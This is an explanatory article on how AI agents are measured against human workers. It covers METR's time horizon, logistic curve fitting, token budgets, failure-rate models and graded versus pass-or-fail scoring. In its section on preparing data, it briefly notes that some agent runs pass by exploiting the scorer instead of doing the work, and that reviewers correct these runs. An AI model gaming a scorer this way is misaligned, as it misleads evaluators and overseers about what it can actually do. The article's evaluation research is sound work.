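# Measuring AI agents against human workers: graded scores, resource budgets and time horizons

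## What is being compared when an AI agent is measured against a person?

Researchers compare AI agents with people by giving both the same tasks and recording how well each does. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, acting, seeing the result and acting again. The best-known measure from such comparisons is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. It expresses an agent's ability as a length of human work. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR wants such figures mainly to judge how soon AI systems could do much of the research that produces better AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the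 abilities needed for this research were also getting harder to measure.

### One task from start to finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, lists a task called cuda_backtesting. The worker receives a Python program that tests trading strategies by replaying them on past market data, and has to make it run 30 times as fast without losing any of its functions. The worker does this by writing custom CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out many calculations at once on a graphics processor (GPU). The paper gives the task's length as eight hours of skilled human work.

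Like most tasks of its kind, cuda_backtesting consists of written instructions, some starting material (code, data, documentation) and a scorer. The scorer is code that marks the finished work, usually from 0 to 1, with no human judge. Here it would have to time the new program and check that its results still match the old program's. Many scorers return only 0 or 1. When a scorer can return values in between, METR picks a threshold and counts anything below it as a failure.

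A task suite is the set of tasks used in a measurement. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are tasks that take a person seconds, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password from a list of four. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and take between one minute and 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, an earlier METR benchmark. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026.

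A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software that turns it into an agent. It passes the instructions to the model, executes the command the model writes, returns the output and asks for the next command. On cuda_backtesting, a model might read the program, measure which lines take longest, write a kernel, compile it, read the error message and fix the error. The loop stops when the model submits its work or reaches a usage limit. An attempt, from instructions to final submission, is called a run. Evaluators repeat the attempt because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives six independent runs per task as the standard.

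Every result therefore applies to a model and a scaffold together. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model take one action at a time. Its Triframe scaffold has the model draft a plan, propose several actions and rate them, and then executes only the highest-rated one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial products with much longer built-in instructions. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and found no statistically significant difference from its own scaffolds for either model. One plausible reason the products did not do significantly better is that people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

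### What more tokens can buy

Models read and write text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computing used to train it. Evaluators usually count it in tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts what the model reads, what it writes and the reasoning in between. Reading adds up quickly because the model rereads the record of its earlier steps at each turn of the loop.

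METR's limit was around 8 million tokens per run when its researcher David Rein recorded an interview for the AXRP podcast in September 2025 (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). The interviewer estimated that this was roughly six Bibles' worth of text. Rein thought that using this many tokens on the longer tasks still cost at least ten times less than paying a qualified person.

An agent with tokens left can keep working. If it has made the trading program 12 times faster, it can measure the program again, find the next slow part and write another kernel. Long runs used to end early because a model can take in only so much text at once. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this limit by replacing the older part of the record with a summary written by the model whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. In their main experiment, they let runs continue for 5 to 30 million tokens.

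The agent can also retry, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions within a run. Depending on the condition, the model was told after each submission either whether its answer was right or only that it had been saved. Retrying helps most where a wrong answer is easy to recognise, as in cuda_backtesting, where the agent can time its own program. In an extreme example cited in METR's review of ways to measure agents, AlphaCode, a system for competition programming, went from almost no correct solutions to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

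The evaluator can also run ten copies of the agent in parallel and keep the best result. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel copies helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the work builds up in files and programs. One would expect them to help little on cuda_backtesting too, because ten copies that each find the easy improvements and stop will leave the same hard ones undone.

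### Why human time stands in for difficulty

METR pays people to do a task to find out how long it takes. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline, and Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For the longer tasks, the participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, with screen and sound recording to deter cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others.

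The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average that one very slow person cannot dominate. Failed attempts do not count. Rein argues that a success proves somebody can do the task in that time, whereas people fail for many reasons, including boredom, an unfamiliar tool, or a pay scheme that rewards giving up early and moving on to an easier task. For 21 tasks without usable baselines, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

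Measuring tasks by the time they take a person gives a scale that runs from seconds to days, wide enough to include both GPT-2 from 2019 and much later models. An ordinary benchmark covers a narrower range of difficulty, and once models score near 100%, its scores no longer distinguish them. Rein also wanted to separate difficulty from expertise. Models could already answer doctoral-level science questions but struggled with long but ordinary tasks. The time a qualified person needs seemed to reflect that weakness better, because it tracks something like the number of actions a task requires.

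Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that this hides real differences between tasks. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to do the second. Rein replied that removing expertise was the intention, and conceded that "number of actions" is hard to define. The better defence is that human time predicts failure well on this suite, whatever makes a task hard. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' success rate on the logarithm of human time, they got an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

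Time works as a scale only if each task is a single, connected piece of work. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. The time also depends on who does the task. The participants came to each task with little or no background, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who had maintained the trading program for years might well need less than eight hours.

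### Human time, running time and time left alone

A time horizon of five hours refers to how long a task takes a person, which is used as a measure of its difficulty, not to how long the agent works. Thomas Kwa, in a note on the measure's limitations for METR (2026), describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error, and they look fewer things up. METR does not publish exact running times because these depend heavily on the setup and on which company hosts the model.

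How long people actually leave an agent alone is a separate question, and depends on trust, the stakes and how often the agent needs to ask something. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the longest turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, was nearly five hours, but that figure is based on how long the tasks take people. If an agent finished cuda_backtesting in 40 minutes, it would have done eight hours of work in human time, and its user would still have to decide whether to watch it the next time.

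### The score curve

METR's review of metrics starts from two curves. The first, s_A(x), is the score an agent reaches after an expenditure of x, and the second, s_H(x), is the score a person reaches after the same expenditure. Expenditure can mean time, tokens or money, but a comparison needs one unit for both sides, and dollars are the natural choice. Ideally x includes every cost, so on cuda_backtesting it would cover GPU time for test runs as well as wages or tokens.

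The figures below are invented, with the speed-up as the score and a person who costs $150 an hour.

| Expenditure | Agent's speed-up, s_A(x) | Person's speed-up, s_H(x) |
|---|---|---|
| $150 (1 hour of human work) | 18× | 2× |
| $600 (4 hours) | 31× | 12× |
| $1,200 (8 hours) | 33× | 30× |
| $2,400 (16 hours) | 34× | 45× |

The agent leads early and then levels off, while the person starts slowly and keeps improving. METR considers this the usual pattern today, though it may not last.

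A pass-or-fail result uses very little of such a table. The evaluator fixes one budget for the agent, x̄, and one threshold, s̄, and records a 1 if s_A(x̄) ≥ s̄ and a 0 otherwise. With the threshold at 30×, the same agent fails on a budget of $150 and passes on $600. The evaluator also reduces the human results to one point, the smallest expenditure at which s_H(x) reaches s̄, which here is $1,200 or eight hours. HCAST finds that point by setting a target score and timing people until they reach it. RE-Bench instead gives people eight hours and uses their average score as the threshold.

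Tasks with only right and wrong answers also have score curves if s(x) is the probability of success. For either kind of task, evaluators can record the score at intervals during one long run or start separate runs with different budgets. The two methods may give different results, because a worker who expects to have a week will plan differently from one who expects to have a day.

### METR's two complaints about its own measure

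METR's July 2026 paper *Expenditure Horizon*, by Tom Cunningham and three colleagues, describes two limitations of the time horizon. The first is that pass-or-fail scoring throws away information whenever a task offers richer feedback. In the table, the agent that reaches 18× on $150 gets the same zero as an agent whose program crashes, and speed-ups of 31× and 60× get the same score. Because of this lost information, evaluators need more runs to detect a difference between two agents.

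The other is that the method does not fully specify what the agent or the person may use. METR's agents work under token and time limits, but the definition of the time horizon does not set those limits. It also does not set how much computing either side may spend on experiments, how many days they may take or how often they may consult the scorer. METR thinks this matters little as long as the agent's curve flattens at a cost far below a person's wages, which is roughly the situation Rein described in 2025. It matters much more once agents keep improving at human levels of spending, or when something other than tokens is scarce. The paper proposes the expenditure horizon, which compares agent and person at equal budgets in dollars, including the cost of experiments. On cuda_backtesting, the budget would include the cost of every test run on the GPU, which a token limit leaves out.

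## How is a time horizon calculated?

METR calculates a time horizon by comparing an agent's success rate on each task with the time the task takes people. It fits a falling curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%. Kwa and colleagues set out the method in 2025. METR has since corrected the fitting procedure but kept the formula.

### Preparing the data

Fitting a falling curve requires some tasks that an agent nearly always completes and others that it nearly always fails. HCAST and RE-Bench provide only failures for early language models such as GPT-3, which scored zero on both. Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote the suite's 66 very short tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). These cover choosing a file, deciding which team should look into an alert, routing a request, completing a word of code and doing simple arithmetic. The writers had not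 seen any model attempt the tasks, so they could not tailor the difficulty to the models. GPT-3 got 65% of SWAA right and GPT-2 got 40%, although guessing alone scores 25% on some of the multiple-choice questions.

The human time for most HCAST tasks is then the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in 40, 60 and 150 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 150, or about 71 minutes, while the ordinary average is 83. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are spread roughly evenly around their centre on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicted the models' results better. Ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer, according to Thomas Kwa's note on limitations for METR.

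RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, the time people had for them. The usual timing procedure adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead to every attempt, so for SWAA, METR staff answered the questions in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. For tasks without baselines, the researchers estimated times from informal trial runs and similar tasks. All of these times contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, also found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%.

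Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. Before using the results, METR looks for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, several reviewers examine them, and METR changes the score where necessary. An agent that passes five of its eight runs on a task has a success rate of 0.625.

Some tasks are closely related. HCAST, for example, has a family of crossword tasks that differ mainly in grid size, and an agent that can do one can probably do several. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Nine related tasks get a weight of one third each and together count as much as three unrelated tasks, which is a compromise between counting them as nine tasks and counting them as one. In a 2026 post on its modelling choices, METR reports that dropping the weights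 changes time horizons by less than 10%.

### Fitting the curve

The curve gives the probability p that the agent succeeds on a task with a human time of t:

logit p = a − b log₂ t

Here logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely and negative when failure is. The number a sets the agent's general level, and b sets how steeply its success falls with task length, since each doubling of the human time lowers the logit by b.

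At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ t = a/b and the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). For any other probability p, the horizon is 2^((a − logit p)/b). Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ converts a logit back into a probability and the two numbers to estimate are β and the 50% horizon, h. With natural logarithms, β = b/ln 2.

If t is measured in minutes, an agent with a = 4.144 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^(4.144/0.6) = 120 minutes, or two hours. The logit of 0.8 is ln 4, or 1.386, so the agent's 80% horizon is 2^((4.144 − 1.386)/0.6), or about 24 minutes. Each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The odds are even at two hours, so at four hours they are 0.55 to 1, a 35% chance of success.

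In practice the calculation runs the other way: METR has the successes and failures and needs a and b. It chooses the values that make the observed results most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. For each task, the computer evaluates

w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where w is the weight, S the observed success rate and p the curve's prediction, and searches for the a and b that give the highest total. One HCAST task, munge_data, asks for a script that converts data from one format to another and takes people 56 minutes. The curve in the example predicts a 66% chance of success there, so passing five runs out of eight would fit it well. A wrong prediction costs most when the curve was nearly certain. If it gives 99.9% for an easy task and the agent fails, that run contributes ln 0.001, or −6.9, where a failure at 50% would contribute only −0.7.

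Until March 2026, METR's code also penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The method resembles item response theory, which test designers use to estimate both the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from the answers. Adding a new test-taker can therefore change everybody's results. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of its human time, so it can fit each agent separately. This assumes that difficulty for an agent rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found it nearly flat for tasks with human times between 2 and 30 minutes.

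To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the whole fit on thousands of data sets resampled from the real one. It builds each by randomly drawing task families, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, with repeats allowed. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all agents in similar ways, so comparisons between agents are somewhat more certain than the individual figures.

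### Why 50%, and what an 80% horizon adds

METR uses a 50% success rate mainly because it is the easiest level to estimate. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds at a given rate requires many tasks of about that length. At 50%, a few unlucky runs or faulty tasks change the result relatively little. Long tasks are still a constraint, and METR warns that its current task suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

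Many jobs require a success rate above 50%, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. In the 2025 data, these were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Kwa and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a stricter standard would change their estimate of the rate of progress. The estimate barely changed, as the 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

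This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. The parameters a and b determine the 80% horizon, and its distance from the 50% horizon depends only on the slope. Kwa points out in a note that an agent's 80% horizon can fall even when the agent improves on long tasks that it completes only 20% of the time, because the improvement can make the curve shallower.

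METR demonstrated the reverse case with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. In the real data, a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 80% at shorter tasks and 50% at longer ones.

The differences in slope between agents may be mostly noise. METR tested several curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the agents' results on the missing family. The version in which all agents share one slope predicted these results best. If that version is right, every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so reporting both adds no information about how two agents differ. The 80% figure still shows how much shorter a task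 has to be before an agent becomes fairly dependable.

### Why METR does not report 99%

Much useful work needs more than 80% reliability, but a 99% horizon is far harder to measure. In the worked example, the fitted curve reaches 99% at tasks that take people 36 seconds. Checking that figure would require many realistic tasks lasting well under a minute, which are hard to design and to time people on. This is one reason METR gives for not reporting a 99% horizon. METR expects that horizons at higher reliability have grown at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but it has not measured them.

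Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three of them, so the estimate would depend on whether the suite included the few kinds of task the agent fails. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were impossible because of a bad scorer or a missing file, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent would have a 99% horizon of zero, though its 50% horizon would barely change.

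### A constant rate of failure

With a different assumption about how agents fail, one could work out the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon without measuring it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far it has already got. The probability of completing a task is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

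where h is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent with a horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task always squares the probability of success.

The model would hold if a long task were a chain of steps, each with an independent risk of failure, and any one failure ruined the result. It also explains why an agent that can do an eight-hour task cannot be counted on to do a sixteen-hour one by doing eight hours of work twice, since it has to get through both halves without failing.

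The model has only one number to estimate, so the ratios between horizons are fixed. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), which gives 39 minutes for the agent in the example instead of METR's 24 minutes. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Ord drew such curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged the overall fit about as good as that of METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the constant rate because it was simpler, and asked for a proper statistical comparison.

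Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The curve is p = 2^(−(t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. With k = 1 it is identical to Ord's curve, which assumes a constant failure rate. With k below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and with k above 1 it rises. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the constant rate was probably wrong. He was persuaded because k was below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

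The table shows what the three curves predict for an agent with a two-hour horizon. METR's curve uses b = 0.6, and the Weibull curve uses k = 0.6.

| Human time | METR's curve | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% | 82% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% | 35% |
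| 8 hours | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% | 9% |

Assuming a constant failure rate overestimates agents' success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. The measured horizons are consistent with this, since the 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, while a constant rate implies about three times.

Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, and the two did about equally well in METR's test on missing task families. But they give very different horizons at high reliability. In the example, the 99% horizon is 36 seconds on METR's curve and 6 seconds on the Weibull. Ord reports a twentyfold difference when the curves are fitted to the real data. He leans slightly towards the Weibull as the more plausible curve before considering the data, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain with either curve.

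### What the shape of the curve says about a single task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling failure rate can appear even when every task has a constant failure rate, if some tasks have higher rates than others. Curves like these therefore cannot establish that agents become less likely to go wrong once they have got through the early part of a task.

Suppose half the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Over the whole set, the agent succeeds on 45% of two-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would predict 20% on four-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 36%, because nearly all the successes come from easy tasks. Ord raised the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant rates can account for any curve of METR's form whose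 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. This includes the example and most of the agents Kwa and colleagues measured.

If an agent always passes certain tasks in repeated runs and always fails others of the same length, the difference lies in the tasks. Zhao used another team's figures on how often all four runs of a METR task succeed, which give a k of about 1.6. The failure rate would then rise during a task, whereas Hamilton's curves suggest that it falls.

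That calculation also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where a program can check every step. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 24-step and 48-step versions of 100 chains, eight times each. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions, but the model got them right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version and 573 of 800 on the long one. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Arithmetic chains are very different from software projects, but if early steps get harder when the task is longer, no curve fitted to final results can show how the risk of failure changes during the work. METR's curve is best read as a summary of results across tasks, which is all the 50% horizon requires.

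### The rule for token limits

The formula doesn't include a budget, so METR sets the token limit high enough for the success rate to level off. Kwa and colleagues plotted success against the cost of the tokens used. Every model in the plot did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving far below the limit. The plot left out o3 and o4-mini, the two newest models in the study. In current evaluations, METR checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens.

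This rule is sensible for an agent whose success really has levelled off, because the exact limit no longer matters and evaluators do not have to find one figure that suits every model. But METR does not specify how small the gains must be before success counts as level. If success rose by two percentage points with each doubling of the budget, one evaluator might call that level while another kept going. An average over the whole suite can also hide continued gains on the hardest tasks. The 66 SWAA tasks need very few tokens, so success on them stays flat whatever the limit, while success on eight-hour tasks may still be rising.

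Levelling off also depends on how the agent uses its tokens. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in 16 of them the model had given up early or submitted work without checking it. A higher token limit doesn't help an agent that has already submitted. A scaffold that made the same model check its work, or ran several copies and picked the best result, might have turned some of those failures into successes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds made limited use of inference compute, even though more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of paying a software engineer $143.61 an hour for the same work.

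Two agents with the same time horizon may have cost very different amounts to run.

### What a horizon of four hours means

Suppose METR reports that an agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours. This means that METR ran a particular model in a particular scaffold on its task suite, with a token limit it considered sufficient, and that the curve fitted to the results crosses 50% success at a human completion time of four hours. If a new task of the same kind takes a skilled newcomer four hours, the best prediction is that the agent has a 50% chance of completing it.

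The agent fails some tasks shorter than its horizon and completes some longer ones. If its curve has the slope used in the example, it completes 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

An even chance of success on four-hour tasks is an average, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, six runs in a row would all have succeeded on only one task in 64. Trying again is therefore worthwhile on some tasks and almost useless on others, and users can't tell from the horizon which kind they have.

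Whether to give an agent a task also depends on how serious a failure would be and how easy it would be to notice. Kwa gives the example of work that is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. He adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that can be automated. The agent may need help half as often, but the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

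A four-hour horizon also doesn't show whether the agent is better or worse than a person on four-hour tasks. Human time is calculated only from people who succeeded, and on the longer tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people in the study, the human time horizon was about an hour and a half, even though the pay scheme covered up to eight hours per task. They think this figure is artificially low because people had an incentive to give up early. Even so, the result means that an agent's four-hour horizon can't be compared with a person's eight-hour working day as if both measured endurance.

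The time horizon is also specific to METR's mix of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Kwa reports that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, an agent with a four-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of about two to six minutes on screen-based tasks.

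## What does a pass-or-fail score leave out?

METR fits its curve to passes and failures, so if the pass mark is 100 points, an agent that scores 95 gets the same zero as one that scores 5.

Models often make partial progress on long tasks without passing them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks carried out by typing commands into a terminal, and scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for incomplete or imperfect work. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached the pass mark of 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05. The remaining 491 runs, or 63%, made progress that a pass-or-fail score would ignore. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both passed no tasks, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and reached 0.94 on one task, while Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10.

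A pass-or-fail score also hides differences between passing results. In some tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of command-line tasks, the tests measure a quantity such as running time but record only whether it met a limit. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-ran 13 of these tasks and kept the measurements. On a portfolio-optimisation task, three models passed in every run, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speed-up of 10.9 times, against 1.3 times for the other two.

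### Why graded scores can need fewer runs

METR regards a time horizon based on graded scores as much more statistically efficient than the usual one, meaning that it reaches the same precision with less data. An invented example shows how large the saving can be. Agent A averages 60 points on a task and agent B averages 70. Both agents' scores vary from run to run in a bell curve with a standard deviation, σ, of 15 points. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Δ, with a conventional 5% significance test. Comparing average scores takes

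n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

runs of each agent, which comes to about 35. With a pass mark of 100, A passes 0.4% of its runs and B passes 2.3%. Nearly every run now returns the same zero, and the evaluator needs about 570 runs of each agent. Even the best pass mark, 65, requires about 54 runs, and to choose it the evaluator would have to know roughly how well the agents do before testing them.

The advantage is less consistent on real benchmarks. Dong and colleagues scored published runs in several ways and sorted the ten best models into tiers, grouping models that could not be reliably distinguished. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the official graded score gives three tiers. When they instead passed a run only if it matched the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier. Partial credit for runs below the median human's level did not separate the models, because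 nearly half of the runs were above it. Credit for the margin above that level restored the three tiers.

On METR's data, where fewer than 4% of runs beat the reference, Dong and colleagues found three tiers whether they used pass-or-fail scoring or partial credit. They could not test credit beyond the reference because the published METR scores stop there. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring did slightly better, with four tiers against three, because a few extreme values added noise to the graded scores. A more detailed score reduces the number of runs needed only when the extra detail reflects ability more than noise. It does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

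### How moving the pass mark can reverse a ranking

Suppose one agent scores 80 in each of ten runs, and another scores 100 in four runs and 20 in the other six. The erratic agent wins by four passes to none if the pass mark is 100, but the steady agent wins by ten to four if the pass mark is 75. Both rankings are correct, but a reader who sees only one will not know that a different pass mark would reverse it.

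*Claw-Eval* (2026) ranked agents by the share of tasks they passed in all three attempts, then tested how much the ranking changed with the pass mark. Raising the mark from 0.75 to 0.80 changed the ranking little, with a Kendall correlation of 0.93 between the two orders (1 would mean identical orders). Raising it to 0.90 lowered the correlation to 0.74. If there are no ties, that means about one in eight pairs of agents switched order.

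Larger changes to the scoring rule sometimes affect the order less. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) rescored stored runs from three benchmarks of office work, comparing a rule that requires every check to pass with the average share of checks passed.

| Benchmark | Runs passing every check | Average share of checks passed | Rank correlation between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 0.2% | 29% | 0.975 |
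| TheAgentCompany (a simulated company) | 15% | 34% | 0.986 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 80% | 89% | 1.000 |

The scores changed a lot on the legal tasks, but the agents stayed in nearly the same order. These comparisons involve few agents, with only five on HarveyAI-Lab, and Krsteski and colleagues do not claim that the result holds generally. Among the 17 models in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the rank correlation between pass rate and average score was only 0.74. Most of those models had passed three tasks or fewer, so one more pass could move a model several places. Changes in rank order are most likely among agents of similar ability and on tasks that nearly every agent fails.

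### How evaluators compute graded scores

Some tasks already produce a quantity, such as a speed-up, an error rate or a contest result. To average such quantities over different tasks, evaluators have to put them on a common scale. For positive quantities where more is better, Dong and colleagues propose

s = ln(J / J₀) / ln(J₁ / J₀)

where J is the agent's result, J₀ is a baseline and J₁ is a strong reference solution. Matching the baseline earns 0, matching the reference earns 1, and beating the reference earns more than 1. They replace negative scores with zero and cap the rest at 3. Work that fails a separate validity check gets zero, however good the number looks. In cuda_backtesting, the task of speeding up a trading program, the original program could serve as the baseline and the required 30-fold speed-up as the reference. A speed-up of 18 times would then score 0.85, and one of 60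 times would score 1.20.

The score is logarithmic because it should not depend on the unit of measurement and because successive improvements should add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice the credit of doubling it once. If f(x) is the credit for an x-fold improvement, the second requirement is f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions that satisfy it are multiples of the logarithm.

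When a task has a natural order, evaluators can count the milestones an agent completes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given every run in the study a zero and hidden the improvement.

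A weighted checklist suits work with many parts and no fixed order. Li and colleagues calculate the score as

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

where rₖ is the score on part k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight. A part can be a yes-or-no check, such as whether a program passes its tests. It can also be a measurement that earns less credit as the error grows, or the share of levels an agent wins in a game.

PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, arranges its checklist as a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller parts until each item is specific enough to pass or fail. The score for each part is the weighted average of the scores below it. If the code has a weight of 1 and is complete, and the experiments have a weight of 3 and are half complete, the combined score is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.625. PaperBench has no official pass mark.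 *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control their own running time, did not add one, because that would have meant choosing it after the grades were known.

HealthBench, also from OpenAI, uses checklists to grade chatbots' replies to health questions. Doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave them positive or negative points, so a reply can lose credit for dangerous advice. The score is the total points earned divided by the largest possible total. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and a harmful statement loses 6. A reply that meets the first two criteria but includes the harmful statement gets (7 + 5 − 6) / 15, or 0.4, instead of the 0.8 it would get without negative points.

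Both OpenAI benchmarks use a language model to decide which items an answer satisfies, so the score depends partly on the grader. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) compared graders from two companies and found that they ranked the agents identically, but one gave scores about 11.5 points higher. A pass mark of 60 would therefore be easier to reach with that grader.

### Partial and full completion on OSWorld 2.0

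Checkpoints can also describe the finished result, leaving the agent free to reach it in any way. *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark released in June 2026 by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, uses checkpoints of this kind. Its 108 tasks require an agent to do longer pieces of work on a computer, such as editing a video, applying for a visa or rebuilding a mechanical part from a drawing. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

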